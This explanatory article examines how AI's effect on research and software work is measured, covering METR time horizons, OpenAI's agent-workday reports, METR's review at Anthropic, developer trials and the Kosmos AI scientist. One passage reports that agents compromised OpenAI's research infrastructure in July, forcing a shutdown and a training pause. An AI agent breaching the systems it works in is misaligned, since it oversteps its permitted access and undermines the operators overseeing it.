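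Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability on a scale that does not convert difficulty into hours. When they stretched this scale to match METR's, the points lay almost exactly on METR's original chart, so the steady rise is not just an effect of measuring AI in human time. The number of hours that a given level of ability corresponds to is still uncertain, especially at the top of the range. METR's January suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and difficulty could rise more slowly or more quickly beyond that.

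Longer tasks also take more work to time. Having four people attempt a 30-hour task takes up to 120 hours of skilled work, and some of them may fail. BRIDGE, a method published in 2026, tries to avoid this by inferring human times from AI results. It takes tasks from several tests and estimates their difficulty from which models succeed at them. It then uses the tasks with known human times to work out how difficulty relates to the logarithm of time, and estimates the other tasks' times from that relationship.

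Suppose tasks known to take people 15 minutes have a difficulty of 3 on this scale, and those that take an hour have a difficulty of 5. Each extra point then doubles the human time. If models succeed and fail at a new task as they do at tasks with a difficulty of 6, BRIDGE estimates that it would take a person two hours, even though nobody has been timed doing it. Horizons calculated from BRIDGE's estimates double about every six months, close to METR's original result.

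BRIDGE makes it easy to put many existing tests on one scale, but it assumes the relationship between difficulty and human time that Nguyen and Fithian questioned. Where difficulty hardly changes with time, it can't reliably predict how long a task takes, since tasks of similar difficulty could take a person 2 minutes or 30. BRIDGE would also overestimate the length of a task that people find easy and models find hard, such as reading a cluttered diagram. And it can't estimate the length of tasks that no model can yet complete, because it has no successes to work from, so somebody still has to time people on the longest ones.

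## Work handed to agents inside AI companies

METR bases its time horizons on tasks it selects, mostly ones that a program can check. AI companies can also look at the work their researchers give agents every day. OpenAI published two reports on such work in autumn 2026, Google released comparable data with its model Gemini 4 Argon, and Anthropic let METR examine its internal records.

### What counts as a day of agent work

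OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, so this comes to 24.8 agent-hours per human day, as eWeek explains in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI counts agents running in parallel separately, including subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of its task.

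A single agent running day and night works 24 hours a day, three times a person's eight-hour workday. Tunguz (2026), an investor, asks whether the supposed threefold gain in productivity comes only from these longer hours.

An agent's running time doesn't measure how long its work would have taken a person. Eight hours count as a workday whether the agent finishes programming that would take a person a week or spends the whole time failing to fix one bug. Estimating the total human time would require counting completed tasks instead.

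Agent use has grown very quickly. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than OpenAI's researchers worked. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) updates the figures to October, when the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is equivalent to nearly two agents running around the clock for each researcher. On average, more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak.

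Spending has risen even faster. Tunguz puts the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents at 14 dollars a day in late March, over 600 by mid-August and 2,400 in October, about 170 times the March figure. These amounts are based on list prices for outside customers, not OpenAI's own computing costs.

Individual use varied widely around the average. In August, a researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000 worth a day, nearly 12 times the median. Fortune (2026) reported that a few people seemed comfortable running many agents, while most used them sparingly and hesitantly. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day by November. "Researcher" here covers everyone in OpenAI's research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

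### How often agents finish the job

OpenAI's success rates come closer to measuring useful work. An AI classifier reviewed researchers' sessions and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would have taken, which it used as a stand-in for difficulty. Its September report does not describe timing real people or specify whether the estimate assumes a newcomer or someone who already knows the code.

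The classifier could judge only tasks whose outcome could be determined, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain results. This probably leaves out much open-ended work, because it is easier to check that a program runs than that an idea was worth pursuing.

The Rundown AI reports that agents completed 46% of tasks estimated at two to four human hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Over the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

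OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, so a system may meet it and be useful even if, working alone, it fails at nearly two thirds of tasks lasting less than a day.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen gives a success rate of 79% for checking on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. Agents fail 75% of the time on complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

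This spread matters because staff choose what to delegate, and the mix of tasks has changed. OpenAI acknowledges that better models and better choices of what to delegate could both explain the improvement. Suppose researchers delegate only training-run checks and inference coding, and agents' success rates stay fixed at 79% and 25% respectively. If checks rose from 10% to 40% of delegated tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

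The mix of tasks could also have made progress look slower than it was. OpenAI finds that researchers are delegating longer and more high-level work than before, and people tend to hand over harder tasks once they trust an agent with easy ones. Sorting by human time only partly corrects for this, because two tasks that would each take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty.

The success rates can be turned into rough time horizons using the logistic curve from section 5. As an approximation, take every task in a range to have the length in the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.83 hours for the shorter tasks and twice that for the longer ones. For October this gives

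$$\beta=\log_2\frac{0.46/0.54}{0.35/0.65}\approx 0.66,\qquad h=2.83\times\left(\frac{0.46}{0.54}\right)^{1/\beta}\approx 2.2\ \text{hours}$$

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

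The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than the 3.6 months METR reports for its own tasks. The 80% horizon hardly moved, but that result is much less certain because it extrapolates to 80% from a curve drawn through two points, both with success rates below 50%. If it is right, agents have become much better at completing long tasks some of the time but hardly more dependable on short ones.

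### Naam's case against the benchmark trends

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam sees a large conflict between such records and the forecasts that rely on METR's chart. Naam compares the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmark trends imply. For 1 September, the trend gives 26.7 hours for the best models, which Naam calculates is 133 times the length inside OpenAI and 177 times the length inside Google.

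Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes in the table, which would give a ratio of about 98, so Naam's reading of OpenAI's data looks reasonable. Google's similar figure also supports it, since it would be surprising if two companies made the same mistake in choosing what to delegate.

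The 26.7-hour horizon is more doubtful. Naam calculated it by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, into METR's hours. METR did not measure it. METR's own figure of up to 27 hours is for a 50% success rate. If the 80% horizon is four to ten times shorter, as it was on METR's earlier tasks, it would be about 2.5 to 7 hours, or 13 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

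Naam replies to three criticisms, including that ECI may not be the ideal measure and that Anthropic may simply be far ahead. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company has not published records as detailed as OpenAI's, so a comparison with the best models from any company may compare Anthropic's benchmark scores with the everyday work of OpenAI's agents. Naam also gives ratios for matched models of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Matching removes roughly three quarters of the gap, but the remaining gap is still large.

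The other criticism concerns impossible tasks. METR makes sure that its tasks can be solved, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug in someone else's system or get a result that the data do not support. Even a few such requests have a large effect at high success rates. If a fifth of all tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete every one of the others to reach 80%. Removing that fifth from the October figures raises the implied 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 44, so it explains less than a threefold difference.

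The choice of whose time to estimate may explain more. METR's task lengths assume someone new to the code, who may need 5 to 18 times as long as someone who maintains it. If OpenAI's estimates assume one of its own researchers working on familiar code, a 12-minute task could take a newcomer 1 to 3.6 hours. That range overlaps with the 80% horizons that METR's results suggest.

So a factor of 133 greatly overstates how far agents at work fall short of their benchmark results, and nobody can say how much of the gap would remain if both sets of human times were based on the same kind of person. Some of it probably would, because agents fail at more than half of the delegated tasks lasting two to four hours, even though researchers presumably delegate tasks they expect an agent to manage, which should raise success rates. Naam's claim about growth is better supported. The original "AI 2027" scenario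 and extrapolations of METR's chart both have 80% horizons rising much faster from June to October than OpenAI's did. An error in human times that stays the same from month to month cannot explain this difference.

### Why agent time and progress come apart

eWeek points out that OpenAI has not shown that three times the agent runtime produces three times the scientific output. OpenAI itself expects progress to be slower than its measures of activity suggest, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time. Suppose that a researcher spends two days a week writing code and three choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. If agents did all the coding instantly, the same work would take three days instead of five. The researcher would be 1.67 times as fast, whether the agents logged three workdays a day or three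 hundred.

Agents do little of the planning. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Output grew in every phase between January and August, notably in technical help and monitoring experiments, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of the total. In interviews for the November report, researchers complained about agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped to generate key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

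Computing power is another limit, because agents can write more experiments but each one has to wait for chips to run on. In September OpenAI reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter had reached a record, and noted that its computing power had also grown. Two months later, Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, found in OpenAI's newer charts that experiments per researcher had almost levelled off, although researchers' use of agents had grown about tenfold since July and lines of code per contributor about eightfold. The increase in code has not led to a proportional increase in experiments, though some of the extra code may have made experiments better instead of more numerous.

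The value of the extra work probably falls as well. Researchers who had to write everything themselves did the most important things first. Now that another attempt takes only a sentence of instructions, they can start work they would never have spent a day on, like the firm entering its ten-year-old invoices. Some of these attempts will prove useful, but the average one is worth less than the work a researcher chose to spend a day on.

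Agents can also create work. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used for training and brought it back with much stricter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Training fell sharply while teams adapted. A calculation of time saved would have to subtract the time lost to this disruption, but OpenAI's agent-workdays include the running time of the agents involved.

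The staff's valuation of agents gives some idea of their net benefit. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If the remaining 60% with agents would do as well as the full team without them, each person with agents is worth 1/0.6, or about 1.67, people without them. People are not very good at judging such things, and the randomised trials in the next section test productivity more directly. Still, this estimate is far below 5.7. It also describes how much work a team can do, and the resulting models could improve more slowly than that if computing power or good ideas are scarce.

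Anthropic's measure is closer to human time. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Anthropic weights each task by the human time spent on it, though it relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If that 26% had taken people no time, the remaining work would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. Claude presumably also speeds up tasks that people lead, so the full effect could be greater.

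### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the pace of progress itself. A small team spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining Anthropic's records. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team looked at test results for released and unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

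The main public estimate uses an index of benchmark scores, similar to ECI. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models are now gaining points with how fast they gained them before. The Rundown AI gives the result as 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Unreleased models are an important part of the evidence, since adding recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

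METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Applied to the extra 0.9, this would mean that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is close to the figure implied by OpenAI's survey, but the agreement may well be a coincidence, because the first figure concerns benchmark scores and the survey concerns how much staff value their tools.

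The estimate depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses, and 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. Progress could be slower on research with less clear goals, where OpenAI's staff find agents weakest.

The public also cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed this evidence. Anthropic explained that the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions and lists the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the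 next year, but Mowshowitz notes that the analysis of bottlenecks was redacted. METR also acknowledges that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing it all might not settle the matter.

A rival explanation relies only on public data. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, notes that OpenAI's scores on ECI began rising about twice as fast that year, when the company introduced models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's scores did not begin rising about twice as fast until late 2025, so Anthropic may have gained the same one-off benefit from the same technique, only later.

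This explanation fits the lower estimate of 1.4 when other companies' models are included, because the industry's best scores would rise more steadily if one company sped up after another already had. METR also gives factors other than AI assistance a larger role in late 2025. A one-off gain from a training technique would leave Anthropic's pace at its new level, while a gain from AI assistance should grow as the assistants improve. Grendel1209 gives another reason to doubt that AI assistance nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so AI assistance should have had a clear effect there as well.

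The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work. The company's public risk report in August put AI's effect below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

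METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concludes from METR's findings that it had, though Cotra took no part in the investigation and did not see the redacted evidence. The published benchmark data cannot show whether Anthropic is above or below two, because the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

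## Trials of the time AI saves programmers

The OpenAI staff who valued their agents at 40% of their team's headcount had to imagine working without the agents. A programmer who finishes a task in two hours with AI can report that time but can only guess how long the task would have taken without AI, because the programmer can't go back and do it for the first time again.

A randomised trial estimates the time AI saves by comparing averages rather than guessing. For each task on a list, researchers randomly decide whether the programmer may use AI. The two groups of tasks should therefore be about equally hard on average, so the times without AI show roughly how long the other group would have taken without it. The trial measures an average effect, not the time saved on any particular task.

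### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial METR ran with 16 open-source developers. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour to do tasks they had already planned, such as fixing bugs and adding features. Each task took about two hours.

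The developers described each task and forecast how long it would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial ran from February to June 2025, so it tested much weaker tools than programmers have now.

METR measured the proportional change in time:

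$$\Delta=\frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}}-1$$

Across 246 tasks, $\Delta$ was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. At that rate, a two-hour task would take 23 minutes longer when the developer could use AI. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the forecasts showed that the AI group had slightly harder tasks by chance, and the 19% corrects for this. Lijo reanalysed the data with another reasonable way of averaging and got 24%. Lijo also calculates that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks, because the trial timed each task only once.

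The developers had forecast that AI would shorten their tasks by 24%. After the trial, they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted a reduction of 39%, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%. The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was mainly about the effect of AI.

Becker and colleagues looked for an explanation in 143 hours of screen recordings. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting, reviewing the results and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They also often had little to gain from help because they knew their projects so well. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result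 to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI could have saved a lot of time even in early 2025.

### The 2026 follow-up

METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. The following February, METR (2026) published results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18%. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4%. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

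These estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Holding back even one such task can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, and one 20-hour task that AI would cut to two hours. With AI, the whole list takes 22 hours instead of 40, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the ten short tasks, the trial will show no saving.

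Other problems added to the uncertainty. METR had cut developers' pay to $50 an hour, which probably made them less willing to do tedious work. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and had trouble saying how much time they had spent on each task.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found that AI reduced the time for tasks that developers expected it to shorten a lot by 12%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. This supports METR's concern, since developers were most likely to withhold such tasks. METR believes that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

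Researchers can also randomise people instead of tasks, so that nobody has to switch between working with and without AI. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three company experiments with 4,867 developers, a random subset of whom received an early tool that suggested code as they typed. Those with the tool completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be from 6% to 46%. This design doesn't solve METR's problem, because people who rely on AI can still refuse to join a trial that might take it away for weeks.

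### A ten-hour task that takes the AI minutes

Suppose a task takes a programmer 10 hours by hand, and an AI produces an attempt in six minutes, a hundred times faster. The programmer does other work during those six minutes, but spends half an hour writing instructions, an hour and a half checking the attempt and an hour repairing it. The task still takes 3 hours of human work, so the AI has saved 7 hours and made the programmer 3.3 times as fast.

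That assumes the attempt is worth repairing. Suppose that with probability $q$ it is not, and that the programmer discovers this only after the two hours of instructing and checking. Doing the task by hand then brings the total to 12 hours. The average human time is

$$3(1-q)+12q=3+9q$$

and the average saving is $7-9q$ hours.

| Chance of failure | Average human time | Average saving | Speed-up |
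|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 hours | 7 hours | 3.3 times |
| 25% | 5 hours 15 minutes | 4 hours 45 minutes | 1.9 times |
| 50% | 7 hours 30 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 75% | 9 hours 45 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.03 times |
| 90% | 11 hours 6 minutes | −1 hour 6 minutes | 0.9 times |

The AI stops saving time when its failure rate exceeds 78%. Halving the checking time would save 45 minutes on every task.

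People can also be wrong about $q$. A programmer who thinks the AI fails a quarter of the time will expect to save nearly five hours, but if it fails 90% of the time, using it will add an hour. The developers in METR's first trial may have made a milder version of this mistake, since they could work without AI whenever they expected it to slow them down.

Better models reduce the need for checking only gradually. Lijo treats checking as a search for an error. If an error takes five minutes on average to find, each tenfold drop in the error rate saves a careful worker about 11 or 12 minutes of checking, so going from 90% to 99% accuracy saves about as much time as going from 99% to 99.9%. If a missed error leads to ten lost hours later, checking is worthwhile until fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain one. To be 95% confident that a model is that reliable, someone would have to check 352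 of its drafts and find no errors.

### Asking a model how long the work would have taken

Trials are slow and expensive, and they are getting harder to run because of programmers' unwillingness to work without AI. A cheaper approach is to collect records of work people did with AI and ask a language model to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI.

METR (2026) tried this on 5,305 sessions that seven of its technical staff had with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. One model summarised each session. A second, GPT-5, estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed for the same work. METR told it to ignore failed and abandoned work and time spent setting up agents. METR then divided the total by the time each person had spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message.

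In the results, AI cut human time by a factor of about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest figure typically had more than two agents running at once. In the most extreme session, this person typed two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools. The session counted as four minutes of human time, while GPT-5 estimated that the work would have taken an engineer 13 hours.

METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the benefit. To check GPT-5's estimates, it collected 34 estimates from staff and found that GPT-5's were typically within a factor of two or three of them, and usually higher. But the staff estimates were also guesses, not timed work. When several people estimated their own speed-up for a few days' work, every answer was below METR's figure for that person. The method also misses some of the time spent with AI, because it doesn't count a half hour spent reading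 code without typing.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) applies a similar method to 100,000 conversations on many kinds of work. Claude read each conversation and estimated how many hours a competent professional with the relevant background would have needed, and how many minutes the user had spent. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and Claude reduced the time by about 80%. The estimated savings were as low as 20% for checking diagnostic images. One user spent 11 minutes developing a curriculum that Claude estimated would have taken 4.5 hours without AI.

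Anthropic tested Claude's estimates of human time by rewording the question, which changed the answers very little, and by comparing the estimates with recorded completion times for 1,000 software tasks. On a logarithmic scale, Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the real times, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own estimates. This means Claude's estimates accounted for about a fifth of the variation in real times, while the developers' accounted for under half. That is a respectable result given that Claude saw only a title and a short description of each task, but it overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones.

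Nobody checked the user's time, the other half of the calculation, against a clock. Claude cannot see what happens after the conversation. If a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes with Claude, the saving is 80%. If the user then spends another half hour checking and correcting the result, the saving falls to 47%. Failed tasks reduce the saving further. The Decoder reports on a later Anthropic study in which software sent requests directly to Claude, and Claude succeeded at about 60% of tasks under an hour and 45% of those over five hours. Anthropic's productivity estimates fell by half in that study.

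### Work that people would otherwise have skipped

People use AI for some work they would not have done without it, like entering the ten-year-old invoices in section 1. METR calls such jobs "Cadillac tasks". For one staff member, they made up about 47% of the estimated human time in a small sample. METR also cites an internal Anthropic survey in which 27% of the work done with Claude was of this kind.

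Suppose a task would take a programmer ten hours without AI and three hours with it, and the result is worth only four hours of the programmer's time. The programmer would do the task only with AI, and would gain the equivalent of one hour. Anyone who assumes the programmer would otherwise have spent ten hours on it will report a saving of seven hours.

METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) shows with an example how much the possible measures can differ. An engineer works eight hours a day, half on documents and half on pull requests (proposed changes to code). A document takes an hour with or without AI, but AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one.

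In an average day before AI, the engineer wrote four documents and 0.8 pull requests. With AI, the same work would take 4.8 hours, which makes the engineer 1.67 times as fast. In a day with AI, the engineer writes four documents and four pull requests, which would have taken 24 hours without it, a speed-up of 3. The increase in value lies between these two figures. If value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, it rises by a factor of 2.24.

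Researchers who study AI transcripts look only at the new set of tasks, so they get something like the 3. Anthropic's estimate for the whole economy has a related problem. People regularly use Claude for tasks that account for about 11% of US wages, and an 80% time saving makes a task five times as fast. Over ten years, this implies a productivity gain of roughly 0.11 × ln 5, or 18%, which is 1.8% a year. METR objects that, within each kind of task, people choose the jobs that suit Claude. An analyst may give Claude the memos that are easiest to delegate and still write the difficult ones by hand, but Anthropic assumes that all memos go five times faster.

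METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent claimed to be 3 times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the version of the question. METR had expected the gain in speed to be larger than the gain in value. Both figures may be too high, because developers in the first trial judged their own speed badly. METR's own staff, who presumably knew about that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

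### Code written and software released

Researchers can measure what programmers produce instead of guessing how long the work would have taken a person, but they have not agreed on what to count. Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the research in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and found 187 indicators of productivity and related outcomes. Individual studies typically use only five of them.

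*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so the developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. They were active on about one more day a month than before, so they did not get any time back.

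Only part of the doubling can be linked to individual use of AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Output rose by about 12% at first and reached about 1.5 times the old level as people used AI more. The rest of the increase came for everyone at once, and could be due to AI or to something else. Developers also chose how much to use AI, so the most productive may have used it most. The gain was 44% in code projects started since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. This difference fits METR's finding of a slowdown on mature projects.

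Human review did not keep up with the extra code. Each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests, and the share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while AI reviewers took over much of the work. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes, so quality did not suddenly collapse, but problems that make code harder to maintain can take longer to appear.

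Pull requests are not yet finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The effect of using all the available kinds of AI tool shrank at each step towards a release.

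| Measure | Output with AI, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The 180% increase in commits and the 30% increase in releases are not quite comparable. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity* that there is no estimate of how autonomous agents affect releases, because they cannot release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than 30%. A count of releases may also miss improvements, since a team that publishes monthly can put more into each version.

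Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work that remains, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to release. In a simplified version of their model, let $A$ be the amount of code and $B$ the human effort at the next stage, with both equal to 1 before AI. If the two matter equally, output is

$$Y=\left(\tfrac12A^{-3}+\tfrac12B^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponent of −3 reflects their estimate that code and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. If AI raises $A$ to 2.8 and $B$ stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, so further gains would have to come from speeding up the human stage.

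Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this increase would make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive if each line is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people use the extra software. The number of new applications rose in most of the four online marketplaces they studied, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of them, and a growing share had almost no users. The data do not show whether the additional applications are worse or people need more time to find them.

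## Kosmos: a research run said to equal six months of work

Research findings, unlike lines of code or pull requests, have no natural unit to count, so some developers of AI systems for science have asked scientists how long the same findings would have taken them. One such estimate is for Kosmos, an AI scientist that the company Edison Scientific and its academic partners presented in November 2025. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that a single run of up to 12 hours does the equivalent of about six months of a scientist's research.

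### From a dataset to a cited report

A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset of up to about 5 gigabytes and a research goal, such as explaining why cooling protects mouse brains from injury. Kosmos then works in cycles, running up to ten agents in parallel in each one. Some agents write code to analyse the data, while others search the scientific literature. Summaries of their results go into a shared record, called a structured world model, which Kosmos uses to choose the tasks for the next cycle.

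Earlier systems tended to lose track of long investigations because a language model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. With the shared record, an average run can use 166 analysis agents and 36 literature agents, which together execute 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. Kosmos then writes three or four reports that link each statement to a paper or to the code behind it.

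People still do a good deal of work before a run. Kosmos gave the best results when collaborators supplied clean, clearly labelled data, and preparing the data differently sometimes led to different findings. The instructions for a run on solar cells warn that Kosmos had miscalculated one quantity before and tell it to use the researchers' table where the numbers disagree.

### Asking scientists how long it would have taken

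The six-month figure is the average estimate of seven early users who answered a questionnaire. They first recalled a similar claim of their own and how long it had taken them once they had the data. They then read a Kosmos report and counted the findings they considered valuable. Finally, they imagined that their laboratory had received the data on 1 January and estimated how long it would have taken to produce findings like these without AI.

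The average was 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.49. If the seven were a random sample of scientists, the 95% confidence interval for the mean would run from 3.8 to 8.4 months. But they were collaborators with an interest in the project, and the paper lists as authors scientists who evaluated Kosmos's output.

The questionnaire also asked for calendar time and, separately, how many full-time staff would work on the project. Mitchener and colleagues report the months but not the staff numbers. Six months is three person-months if one scientist works half-time, and twelve if two work full-time. Edison's announcement of Kosmos (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025) describes the figure as six months of work by a PhD or postdoctoral scientist. Either way, the figure leaves out the time needed to collect the data, which in biology can be most of the work.

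The scientists also evaluated what Kosmos had found after 5 and 10 cycles. Their estimates roughly doubled between cycle 5 and cycle 20, and the announcement describes the increase as linear. But extending that line back to zero cycles gives about two months of research before Kosmos has done any work. Either the first few cycles produce much of the value, or the scientists' estimates only loosely follow the amount of work Kosmos did.

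Rodriques and Hinks were themselves sceptical of the result and call such estimates "intrinsically suspect". They offer two other reasons to believe that a run equals months of work. One is that Kosmos reproduced three findings that had each taken people about four months. This is better evidence because people did the work, though nobody recorded how much of those four months they spent on it. The comparison also favours Kosmos, because it received data already known to contain a publishable result, while a laboratory with new data may spend four months on it and find nothing.

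### Counting papers and analyses

The other reason is a calculation. Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs 15 minutes to read a paper and 2 hours to do one analysis, and works 174 hours a month. For an average run, this gives

$$\frac{1{,}500\times 0.25+166\times 2}{174}=\frac{375+332}{174}\approx 4.1\ \text{months}$$

The total combines real counts with assumed times. Rodriques and Hinks note that 2 hours is in line with METR's estimate of the length of software tasks that agents could do at the time. But that estimate is about AI agents and software, so it is weak evidence of how long a biologist would take over these analyses. The table shows how the total changes with other plausible times.

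| Time per paper | 30 minutes per analysis | 2 hours per analysis | 8 hours per analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1.2 months | 2.6 months | 8.4 months |
| 15 minutes | 2.6 months | 4.1 months | 9.8 months |
| 1 hour | 9.1 months | 10.5 months | 16.3 months |

But a scientist wouldn't read 1,500 papers to answer one question. Someone who knew the field might spend an hour on each of 100 well-chosen papers. That reading and the same 166 analyses would take 2.5 months.

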